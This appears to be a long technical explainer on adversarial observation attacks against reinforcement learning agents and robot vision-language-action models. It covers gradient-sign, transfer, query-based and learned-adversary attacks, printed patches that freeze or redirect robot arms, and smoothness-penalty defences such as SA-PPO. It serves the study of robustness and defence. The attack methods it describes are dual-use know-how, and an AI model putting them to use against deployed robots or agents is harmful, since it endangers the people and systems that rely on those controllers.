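# Adversarial attacks on neural reinforcement learning policies, and defence by training against a learned adversary

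## Neural policies and the ways to attack them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, collects a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play board and video games, move simulated robots and steer vehicles. An adversarial attack on such an agent is a small change to what the agent observes, chosen to make it act badly. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2017, on agents that play Atari games.

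In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two weaknesses that an attack can exploit. The first is a "vulnerability in function approximators", where the network misreads a slightly altered input. The second is an "intrinsic weakness of policy", which would remain even if the network read every input correctly. The usual remedy for the first is a smoother network. For the second, they propose Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries (ATLA), in which the agent trains against an attacker that learns alongside it. Their most robust agents use both remedies.

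### A robot with eleven readings

In *Hopper*, an environment from the Gymnasium library of standard test tasks, a two-dimensional simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot has to hop forward. The *state* is the situation of the environment at one moment. Hopper's sensors report it as 11 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the three joints, the forward and vertical speed of the torso, and the turning rates of the torso and the three joints. An *action* is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques on the joints. The agent picks a new action every 0.008 seconds. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, and ends early if the robot falls. The simulator counts it as a fall when the torso is at 0.7 metres or lower, or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) or more.

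The *reward* at each step is 1 for staying up, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. A robot that only stands for the whole episode collects about 1,000. Trained agents collect more than 3,000, which requires moving at roughly two metres per second until the end of the episode.

Training usually maximises a *discounted* sum of rewards,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

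where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, use γ = 0.99. At that setting a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its face value, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. Results tables mostly give the plain total per episode instead, and the two scales are far apart: on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the standard agents that Chen and colleagues trained average 5,275 per episode undiscounted and 421.5 discounted.

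A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Its *value* V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onward for an agent that follows π. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and then follows π. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching each next state s′ from s after action a. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

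### Why the policy is a network

In a small problem, a table can hold the best action for every state, but Hopper is too large for that. Dividing each of its 11 readings into ten bands would give a table of 100 billion cells, nearly all of which the agent would never visit. A *function approximator* replaces the table with a formula that gives an output for every possible input and has adjustable numbers called weights. The feedforward policy networks that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2021 have two hidden layers of 64 units, so for Hopper they use about 5,000 weights to cover every state.

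A neural policy can handle many states with relatively few weights because neighbouring states share them, so a correction learned in one state carries over to similar ones. However, ordinary training does not limit how sharply the output can change between two nearby inputs.

Two kinds of agent recur in research on attacks. One, the deep Q-network (DQN), gives each available action a score, which is an estimate of Q(s,a), and takes the action with the highest score. This suits Atari games, where the input is pixels and the joystick allows only a few moves. Training reduces the squared difference between each score and a target computed from the reward the agent received and the scores in the next state. An attack succeeds at a given step if it makes a bad move score higher than the right one.

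Torques vary continuously, so an agent cannot choose them from a list. For robots simulated in MuJoCo, the physics engine behind Hopper, researchers mostly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a network to output the centre of a bell curve for each torque. The agent then draws each torque from its curve. A second network estimates V(s), which the algorithm uses to calculate the advantage A, or how much better an action turned out than the average action in that state. Each update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage. PPO clips the benefit from changing any action's probability too far in one update, which keeps a single batch of experience from changing the policy too much. An attack on a PPO agent changes the torques gradually, and the damage can build up over many steps until the robot falls.

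### The false observation

The standard model of these attacks is the *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced. It adds to the ordinary process an adversary ν and, for each state s, a set B(s) of permitted false observations. One step runs as follows:

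1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The adversary replaces the observation with ŝ = ν(s), chosen from B(s).
3. The agent draws its action a from π(·|ŝ), as if ŝ were true.
4. The environment computes the reward and the next state from s and a. The false observation plays no part in the physics.

They give the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The error does not move the car, but a driving policy that relies on the reading may steer it into a wall. They also assume that the false observation depends only on the current true state and that the adversary does not change over time, which holds for most attacks in use when they wrote.

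Without the set B(s) the problem would be trivial, since an attacker who could show the agent anything would leave it nothing to act on. The usual choice is a single number ε, the *budget*:

B(s) = { ŝ : |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every reading i }

This set is an L∞ ball. At every step, the attacker may alter all 11 of Hopper's readings, as long as none changes by more than ε. The usual values of ε are 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, all applied to readings rescaled to a common range. For Atari, ε is usually 1/255, one step on a pixel's brightness scale. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead applies the limit to the raw sensor values, so the same ε in two papers may not allow equally strong attacks.

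Using the same error budget, ε, for every reading is also a crude way to measure how much harm an attacker can do. Chen and colleagues took a PPO agent with an average total reward of 3,548 on Hopper and added a constant error to one reading at a time. An error of 0.2 in the height cut the total to 2,169. An error of 0.4 in the tilt of the torso left it almost unchanged at 3,584, while the same error in the torso's turning rate cut it to 415. They propose budgets that vary by reading and by state, sized to a stated loss of reward. Most published results still use a uniform budget, and their robustness figures mean little unless ε is reported with them.

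The phrase "robust reinforcement learning" often refers to a different problem, in which the physics changes but the observations stay accurate. In a robust Markov decision process, an opponent picks the worst transition probabilities from a permitted set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats that opponent as an agent whose action in each state is a choice of probabilities. For Hopper, the change might be a heavier torso or a slippery floor. The 11 readings would still be correct, but the same torques would have different effects. Learning to cope with a heavier torso does not by itself teach an agent to cope with a false height reading. Other researchers let the attacker act inside the environment as a second player, and *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows attacks on any component of the process, from the observations to the transitions.

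*Poisoning* attacks corrupt the training data. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that falsify rewards or transitions while the agent is still learning, so that it learns the policy the attacker wants. In the SA-MDP attacks, the agent has finished training undisturbed and its weights are fixed, so the attacker can change only its observations.

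### What the attacker must know and be able to do

Every attacker who targets observations needs access to the channel between the sensors and the policy, and usually needs to see the true reading at each step. Attackers differ in what they know about the agent.

A *white-box* attacker has the network's weights, or at least its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each input. The white-box attack that needs the least computation moves every reading by the full budget in the direction the gradient indicates. Zhang and colleagues designed a stronger one in 2020, the maximal action difference attack. It searches B(s) for the observation that shifts the agent's distribution over actions the most. The attacker needs a copy of the policy network but does not need to know the reward.

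A *black-box* attacker has no access to the target's weights or gradients. The attacker can instead use a *transfer* attack, which involves training a substitute network, computing the perturbation on it by white-box methods, and feeding the result to the real agent. This requires a record of how the target behaves or the means to train a similar agent. In their 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran a transfer attack called Snooping, which other researchers had proposed in 2019. They recorded the target's observations and actions for 100 episodes, trained an imitator on them, ran the maximal action difference attack on the imitator at every step, and passed the altered observation to the target. The imitator had the same architecture as the target, an advantage that a real outsider might not have.

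Building the attack on a substitute instead of the target weakens it much more on some robots than on others. On Ant, where the undisturbed agent averages a total reward of 5,687, the white-box attack cut the reward to 1,759 and the transfer attack only to 3,668. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah the two did about equally well. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why transferred perturbations tend to be weaker: the substitute's gradients do not match the way the target decides, and the perturbations overfit the substitute. Attacks can still transfer between quite different agents. Wu and colleagues report a study of strategy games in which attacks built for a DQN agent kept much of their effect against PPO. An attacker may not even need recordings of the target. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers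 for Robotic Systems* describes an attacker that has only recordings of the task done safely, possibly by another controller.

A *query-based* attacker instead runs the target itself repeatedly and learns from its responses. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes the equivalent for image classifiers, where the attacker treats the model as an oracle that returns either just a decision or a score for each class, and each query typically costs something. Against a reinforcement learning agent, the response can be an action or the reward that follows from it. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning is also query-based, since it needs the target's reward and many practice episodes but no gradients. An attacker probably couldn't get that many episodes with a deployed robot. *SEBA* (2025), which covers agents that act from camera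 images, assumes that the attacker can get neither extensive interaction with the target nor its gradients.

### Natural reward and attack reward

Two measurements describe how robust an agent is. Its *natural reward* is its average total reward per episode with no attacker, and its *attack reward* is the same average under a given attack at a given budget. The difference between them is how much reward the agent loses to that attack. The natural reward also matters by itself, because an agent that always stands still can be robust to every attack without doing its task.

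The attack reward belongs to the pair of agent and attacker. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues subjected one ordinary PPO agent on Hopper to several attacks, all with a budget of 0.075, and averaged each over 50 episodes:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,167 |
| Random noise | Nothing about the agent | 2,101 |
| Critic attack | Gradients of a value estimate | 1,464 |
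| Maximal action difference | Gradients of the policy | 1,410 |
| Robust Sarsa | Gradients of the policy and of a separately trained value estimate | 794 |
| Learned adversary | The agent's behaviour and reward only | 636 |

This agent kept two thirds of its normal performance under random noise, so a researcher who tested only random noise would have overestimated its robustness. The strongest attack in the table is a black-box attack, so an attacker who knows more about an agent does not necessarily do more harm.

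The true worst case is the reward under the *optimal adversary* ν*, the one that drives the agent's expected reward as low as the budget allows. Write J(π∘ν) for the expected reward of policy π when adversary ν supplies its observations. Then by definition

J(π∘ν*) ≤ J(π∘ν) for every permitted ν.

Any attack that someone runs is one such ν, so the agent's reward under it is an upper bound on the worst-case reward, up to the sampling error of a few dozen episodes. The Hopper agent's worst-case reward is therefore about 636 or lower, but the table does not show how much lower. An attack may fail because the agent is robust or because the attacker is poor. A lower bound on the worst-case reward requires a *certificate*, a proof that no perturbation within the budget can push the reward below a stated value.

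Researchers therefore try many attackers and report the lowest reward. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 learned adversaries against each agent, with different training settings, but even that may be too few. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran 432 differently tuned attackers against agents from six defences and compared the strongest 5% for each. These groups of attackers hardly overlapped, so settings that work against one agent often fail against another, and a defence can look strong because nobody tuned an attacker for it. They then used 2,328 learned attackers per agent.

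This weakens comparisons between defences more than it weakens any single figure. If agent A scores 1,200 under attack and agent B scores 1,000, both numbers are only upper bounds on the agents' worst-case scores, and A's true worst case may still be lower than B's. Averaging over attackers does not solve the problem. Andam and colleagues compared five agents, and the one with the highest mean and median scored almost nothing against some of the attackers.

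## The view that the network is the weak point

An agent that plays Pong well can miss the ball after a change to the image that is too small for a person to see. The change carries no information about the ball's position, so a sensible rule for playing Pong would choose the same move with or without it. This suggests that the weakness lies in the network, which turns the image into a move. Image classifiers built from similar networks also fail under tiny changes, and bad planning can't be the cause because classifiers don't plan. A 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues still attributes the weakness of neural networks mainly to their strong dependence on local gradients.

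### The gradient-sign attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that classifiers fail in this way because deep networks behave too much like linear functions. The researchers who first found these failures had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear.

Take a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

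An attacker with budget ε may add to each input xᵢ a change ηᵢ of at most ε in either direction. The score then shifts by

w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ

The attacker can choose each term separately. The term wᵢηᵢ is largest when ηᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The best change is therefore

η = ε sign(w)

and it shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). To push the score down instead, the attacker reverses every sign.

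A network's output is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but close to any given input a weighted sum approximates it, with the gradient in the place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues apply this to the loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong the output is when the input is x, the network's weights are θ and the right answer is y:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the gradient-sign attack. It computes the gradient only once per image, so it takes very little computation. It works as long as the approximation holds over a distance of ε. Designers make this likely by building networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

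On images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. People could still read the digits. The linear classifier did worse than the deeper network, so depth cannot be the cause of the vulnerability.

### Many small changes in the same direction

The attack gains strength from the number of inputs. Atari agents usually receive the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 × 84 pixels, which makes 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that every weight has a size of 0.01 and that ε is 0.001. The gradient-sign attack then shifts the score by

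0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224 ≈ 0.28

If someone changes every pixel by the same 0.001 but picks each sign at random, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n such terms is typically about √n times the size of one term, so the score shifts by about 0.00001 × 168 ≈ 0.0017. The attack moves the score 168 times as far. If the score is the best action's lead over the second best, and that lead is 0.1, the attack reverses the choice and random changes practically never do.

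For Hopper's 11 readings, the same calculation gives a ratio of √11, or about 3.3. The number of inputs therefore explains much less about Hopper than about Atari, but Hopper agents also fail badly under attack. Part of the reason may be a fault in the decision rule, which can exist even in a gridworld where the agent uses no network.

The linear picture also leaves several things out. The ratio of √n assumes that all weights are equally large, and it falls towards 1 as a few inputs come to dominate. On Hopper, where an error in the torso's turning rate did far more damage than the same error in its tilt, the true ratio is probably below 3.3. In a real network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss a better direction. Many later attacks instead take several small gradient-sign steps and recompute the gradient after each. The calculation also covers only one score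 at one moment, so it cannot show whether a wrong action lowers the agent's total reward.

### Atari agents in 2017

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the gradient-sign attack to agents that play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained agents with the same network architecture using DQN and two algorithms that train a policy network directly, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). For each game and algorithm, the researchers trained five agents from different random starting weights, kept at most three of the best, and averaged each result over ten runs.

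Game frames don't come labelled with the right move, as a classifier's training images do, so Huang and colleagues treated the action the agent rates highest as correct. This makes sense only if the agent already plays well. The attack then lowers the probability of that action. DQN needed an extra step because a tiny change to the image usually leaves its highest-scoring action the same, which makes the gradient zero. The researchers converted DQN's scores into probabilities to compute the attack, but let the agent play by its usual rule.

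They compared the L∞ budget with two others:

- The L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε√n.
- The L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes to εn, which the attacker spends on the pixels with the most influence. With ε = 0.001 and 28,224 inputs the sum is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

The attacks lowered the reward in every game and for every training algorithm. In many cases, an L∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the reward by half or more. DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others, especially to L∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. At the same ε, the L1 attacks lowered the reward the most.

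A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on a pixel's 8-bit brightness scale. Once converted to an ordinary 8-bit image, the attacked frames are indistinguishable from the originals. This is strong evidence that the network is the weak point, because no player could learn anything about the game from such a change. The attack is also of limited practical use, because a screen or an ordinary image file couldn't carry so fine a change and the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software.

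The L1 attacks are weaker evidence for this view. In one Pong frame, the best L1 attack painted a false ball below the real one. A network that read every pixel correctly would also detect the false ball, so the failure may come partly from the decision rule.

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared the gradient-sign attack with random noise on an A3C agent for Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, but noise of up to 0.05 ruined its play. The attack succeeded at far lower levels, and most of the tests used 0.001. The agent saw a single frame of 42 × 42 pixels, for which the linear picture predicts that noise must be 42 times as large as the attack to have the same effect. The measured gap is of about that order, although the noise only brightened pixels, so the coin-toss calculation does not apply exactly.

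Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent chose as they moved one frame's pixels along the attack direction and along a random direction. The map was a patchwork in which small steps switched the choice between moving up, moving down and staying still. A linear score would not do this, so the result counts against a purely linear explanation. Retraining on noise or on attacked frames made the agent more resistant, but in the frame they examined the patchwork became, if anything, more fragmented. The result still suggests that the network is the weak point, since no good rule for Pong would reverse the paddle several times over invisible differences.

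### Attacks computed on a different network

Huang and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, though they had some reason to expect these to fail. Unlike a classifier, which learns from a fixed set of images, a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data. So two agents with different starting weights play differently, see different frames and might learn to rely on different features.

The attack was tested with two kinds of attacker that lack access to the target network. The first knows the game, the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, and computes the perturbation on another agent that it trains from a different random start. The second does not know the training algorithm either, and uses an agent trained with a different one. Full access lowered the reward most, transfer between random starts lowered it less, and transfer between algorithms lowered it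 least. For most games, even transfer between algorithms lowered the reward substantially, especially at larger ε, and with an L1 budget it came close to the attack with full access.

The linear picture suggests why an attack can work well with only partial knowledge of the target. If the signs of the attacker's gradient match the target's on 60% of the pixels, only slightly better than chance, the matches outnumber the mismatches by 20% of the pixels. In the earlier example, the score would still shift by 20% of 0.28, or 0.056, which is more than 30 times the effect of random signs. With 11 inputs, the same 60% agreement would shift the score less than random signs typically do.

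Transfer is less dependable on robot tasks. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, attacked five kinds of policy for a simulated arm, all trained to imitate human demonstrations from 84 × 84 images. For each policy they computed one perturbation in advance, with a budget of 0.0625, and added it to every frame. In a task called Square, the arm has to fit a square nut over a rod. With access to the weights, the attack cut the success on Square of diffusion policies, which build up an action by removing noise in stages, from 96% to 1%. Perturbations computed on a diffusion policy also transferred well on Square, leaving the simplest imitators with 4% success, against 64% under random noise. Perturbations computed on the simplest imitators hardly affected diffusion policies, which succeeded 93% of the time, against 96% under random noise. On Lift, where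 the arm only has to raise a cube, transferred attacks mostly did little.

All five kinds of policy used the same type of image encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features. Kalra and colleagues leave open whether transfer comes from shared visual features, similar architectures, similar training losses or similar behaviour on the task. Transfer therefore does not settle the dispute over the cause, because perturbations would transfer between agents that share a flawed way of reading images and also between agents that share a fragile way of doing the task.

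### Why errors accumulate over an episode

An agent's wrong action changes the state of the environment and therefore everything the agent observes afterwards, whereas a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next. The agent may end up in situations that were rare in training, where its network is less reliable even without an attacker.

Research on imitation learning has studied this problem without attackers. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) measures a policy's errors on the states that the policy itself reaches. In the worst case, the loss from errors grows with the square of the episode's length, which is the barrier named in the title of *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). For example, if an agent makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 steps, it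 will make one in about a tenth of 1,000-step episodes, on average halfway through, and so lose about 50 steps per episode. Doubling the length doubles both the chance of a mistake and the steps lost to it, which raises the average loss to about 200. An agent that can recover from its mistakes loses less. Reinforcement learning gives an agent practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but not from those an attacker would choose for it.

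An attacker can also save effort by choosing when to attack. Kos and Song attacked their Pong agent only when its estimate of future reward was high, which happened in about 120 frames per game. This did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, which amounted to about 125 frames per game. They could also compute a perturbation once every ten frames and reuse it in between without weakening the attack.

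Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured the accumulation directly in vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They mainly attacked a version of OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion weights, on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They covered 5% of the camera image with an adversarial patch, a small square with an optimised pattern. After a set time they removed the patch and let the same policy continue with clean images.

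After two seconds under the patch, the policy completed only 36.2% of the longer tasks that it would otherwise have finished. To test whether the size of the errors alone explained this, Wu, Guo and colleagues ran the policy without a patch and added random errors of the same size to its actions. The policy recovered in 89.9% of cases, and in 87.0% when the errors always pushed in one direction. So the attack led the arm into situations that were harder to escape than those caused by equally large random errors. No object left the workspace and every failure came from running out of time, so the arm had not wrecked the scene. The researchers did not identify the mechanism, and they tested only one family of patches, in simulation.

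The result does not clearly support either side of the dispute. The network misreads the image while the patch is present, but the policy still fails after the patch is gone and the images are accurate. This later failure occurs either because the network handles unfamiliar states badly or because the policy never learned to recover.

### Larger policies in 2025 and 2026

Larger networks have not removed the weakness. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, attacked OpenVLA with repeated gradient-sign steps. They used only the gradients of its image encoder, and pushed the encoder's features for the altered image away from those for the original. They did not use the language model that chooses the actions. Without any perturbation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks on LIBERO. Random noise hardly changed that, whereas the attack produced a sharp rise:

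| Budget per pixel | Failures under random noise | Failures under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 24% | 39% |
| 4/255 | 25% | 91% |
| 8/255 | 24% | 100% |

Using six gradient steps instead of four raised the failure rate at 4/255 to 100%. Altering only the 10% of image patches with the highest encoder attention produced a 91% failure rate with four steps.

Researchers found the same gap between noise and attack on Atari in 2017. However, OpenVLA still completed most tasks at a budget of 2/255, nearly eight times the 0.001 that halved the reward of many Atari agents. OpenVLA's camera image also contains about five times as many numbers as the Atari input, so by the linear argument alone it should be easier to attack. The attacks and tasks differ too much to show whether larger networks are more robust, but the number of inputs alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is.

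Attackers who want a particular failure may need more than a plain gradient attack. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for images that make a robot stop moving whatever instruction it receives. At a budget of 4/255, an attack computed with a single instruction froze OpenVLA in 17% of cases and π₀, another widely used VLA model, in 2.5%. Their own method, which searches for instruction wordings that resist the attack and then optimises the image against all of them at once, froze OpenVLA in 95% of cases and π₀ in 60%. Random noise froze OpenVLA in 8% of cases and never froze π₀. All these attacks except random noise require the model's weights.

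Real robots fail as well, mostly under printed patches. A patch can change a small part of the image by any amount, much as the L1 attacks on Atari did, instead of being limited to a small change in each pixel. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) presents a patch attack that requires no prior knowledge of the model's architecture or the robot. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), printed patches of this type cut the average success of π₀ on a real tabletop arm from 68.0% to 20.3%, over four tasks with 100 trials each. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports that the success of a real arm controlled by OpenVLA fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In that paper's simulated tests, the attack did less damage when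 the movements were short and tightly constrained, because the policy could correct small deviations before they grew.

An adversarial patch also hides part of the view, so a fair test compares it with an ordinary patch. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), OpenVLA failed 23.5% of simulated tasks without a patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one. An adversarial patch made without access to the model's weights raised failures to 86.0%. The attacker may not need a flat print. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), a textured sphere three centimetres across, placed in the scene, lowered the success of π₀ and a second model by 31% to 40% on average.

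Steering a robot towards a chosen goal is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested patches that make an arm pick up the wrong object. The patches worked in 8 of 15 trials on a real arm. When the attackers reused patches on a different variant of the same model, at most 12% succeeded.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that these failures arise from how the network processes the image. The experimenters optimised patches to cause failure while penalising any change to the features that the network computes for the robot's body. With a weak penalty, the patches distorted those features and usually succeeded. When the penalty was strong, the features stayed mostly intact and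 the patches did little more harm than random noise. A patch that cannot distort these features therefore loses most of its effect, although a strong penalty also restricts the attacker in other ways.

OpenVLA and π₀ learned from recorded demonstrations, so these results concern neural policies in general more than reinforcement learning. Recent evidence on controllers trained by reinforcement learning is more mixed. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports 2024 experiments by Shi and colleagues in which advanced walking controllers for four-legged robots failed under sequences of small disturbances that combined false observations, altered commands and physical pushes. The combination succeeded in some cases where a single kind of disturbance did not. A well-trained walking controller can therefore withstand some attacks that reach only its observations.

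### Whether a network could do better

If the network is at fault, a better-trained network should resist adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues point to a theorem that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any function as closely as desired. This includes functions that stay constant around each training image and change only further away. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function, because it rewards correct answers only on the training images, not on the inputs between them.

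They tested this by adding gradient-sign examples to the training of their digit classifier. Its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though it was still highly confident in its wrong answers. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, as the coin-toss calculation would suggest, because random changes almost never point in the harmful direction. Researchers later addressed the problem more directly in policies by penalising sharp changes in the output during training.

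Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, claims that such repairs have a limit for VLA models. Tai defines capability as the information that a policy's action gives about an expert's action, and robustness as the information that the attacked action gives about the unattacked one, minus a correction for information about the perturbation. Tai's theorem is that their sum cannot exceed a total that depends only on the task and the attacker. But the proof adds together separate upper limits for the two quantities, so it does not show that raising one must lower the other. The total is also so loose that a policy could be both capable and robust without coming near it. For OpenVLA at a perturbation budget of 4/255, it is about 5,000 nats (a unit of information), of which the task accounts for about 26.

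## Smoothing the network and proving limits on its errors

If a network's output hardly changes between neighbouring observations, an attacker who can make only small changes to the observations has little influence over the agent's actions. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues used this idea to design a training penalty for several algorithms. They based the penalty on a theorem that bounds how much reward an attacker can take from an agent whose actions change little. The bound is so loose that it is more useful as a reason for the penalty than as a guarantee.

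### From changed actions to lost reward

The theorem uses the *total variation distance* D to measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a false observation changes the agent's probabilities of choosing two actions from 70% and 30% to 60% and 40%, D is 0.1. D ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common.

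Write V(s) for the value of the policy π in state s without an attacker, and Ṽ(s) for its value under the optimal adversary. By Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper,

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|

where max|R| is the size of the largest reward or penalty that a single step can bring.

The proof starts from the fact that an agent under attack behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent with another policy, π′(a|s) = π(a|ν(s)). Zhang and colleagues could therefore use an existing limit, from 2017 research on constrained policy optimisation, on how far apart the values of two policies can be. The 1 in the brackets covers the reward that the agent loses by taking worse actions in the same states. The term γ/(1 − γ)² covers what it loses because those actions lead to worse states, and at γ = 0.99 this term is 9,900. (The published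 proof appears to drop a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first term. Restoring it changes the brackets to 1/(1 − γ)², which raises α by 1% at γ = 0.99.)

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that γ = 0.99, which makes α 19,802. The value of any policy then lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no attacker can reduce it by more than 100. The theorem gives a tighter limit only if D stays below 100/19,802, or about 0.005, in every state. For a PPO agent with a single torque, D stays that small only if the attacker can move the centre of the bell curve by little more than 1% of the curve's standard deviation.

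Part of the problem is that small errors can greatly reduce the reward. For example, a robot on a ledge might earn 1 per step until it falls and nothing afterwards. If an attack makes it take a fatal step 1% of the time, its value drops from 100 to about 50. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is 198, four times the true figure, but even an exact theorem would have to allow for losing half the reward.

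The maximum is also taken over all states, including those the agent never visits. A DQN agent always takes its highest-scoring action, so D is either 0 or 1. If the attacker can switch the action in even one state, the maximum is 1 and the theorem gives no useful limit for the whole policy.

### A penalty on sharp changes

The theorem is a reason to keep D small during training. D is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Because D ≤ √(KL/2), a small KL divergence guarantees a small D.

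For PPO the KL divergence is simple. The network sets the centre μᵢ of the bell curve for each torque i, and the width σᵢ is the same in every state. A false observation can then only shift the centres, and

KL = ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

If an attack shifts one torque by 0.1 and the width is 0.5, KL is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02, so D is at most 0.1. The penalty adds up the worst case of this quantity over the states that the agent visited in its latest batch of experience:

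penalty = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of Σᵢ (μᵢ(ŝ) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

SA-PPO adds this penalty, multiplied by a constant κ, to the ordinary PPO loss. Summing over visited states instead of taking the maximum over all states makes the problem easier to optimise, but the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, because the policy may still change sharply near an unvisited state.

A network that outputs the same torques for every observation has a penalty of zero but would be useless for hopping. The constant κ weights smoothness against reward, and the researchers tried six values between 0.003 and 1. They also raised the budget gradually from zero over the first three quarters of training, so the agent could learn to move before it had to be smooth at the full budget.

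DQN needs a different penalty because its D jumps from 0 to 1 at the point where another action takes the lead. SA-DQN instead penalises a shrinking lead. Let a* be the action with the highest score in the true state s. The penalty is

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*)], −c }

where c is a small positive number. The inner expression is the best rival's score minus that of a*, at the observation that suits the rival most. If a permitted change to a Pong frame lets "stay" overtake "up" by 0.05, the frame adds 0.05 to the penalty. Training can lower the penalty until "up" leads by c at every permitted observation, and a larger lead brings no further benefit. This treats the agent's own choice as the correct label, much as Huang and colleagues did when they attacked Atari agents, so it makes a bad choice as stable as a good one.

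Zhang and colleagues also wrote a version for deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that outputs each torque as a single number instead of a bell curve. This version penalises the Euclidean distance between the agent's action at s and its action at ŝ.

### Searching for the worst observation

All three penalties contain a maximum over B(s), so each training update has to solve a small attack problem for every state in the batch. For PPO, ordinary gradient search can't start from the true observation. The penalty is zero when ŝ = s and positive nearby, so the true observation is a minimum, where the gradient is zero.

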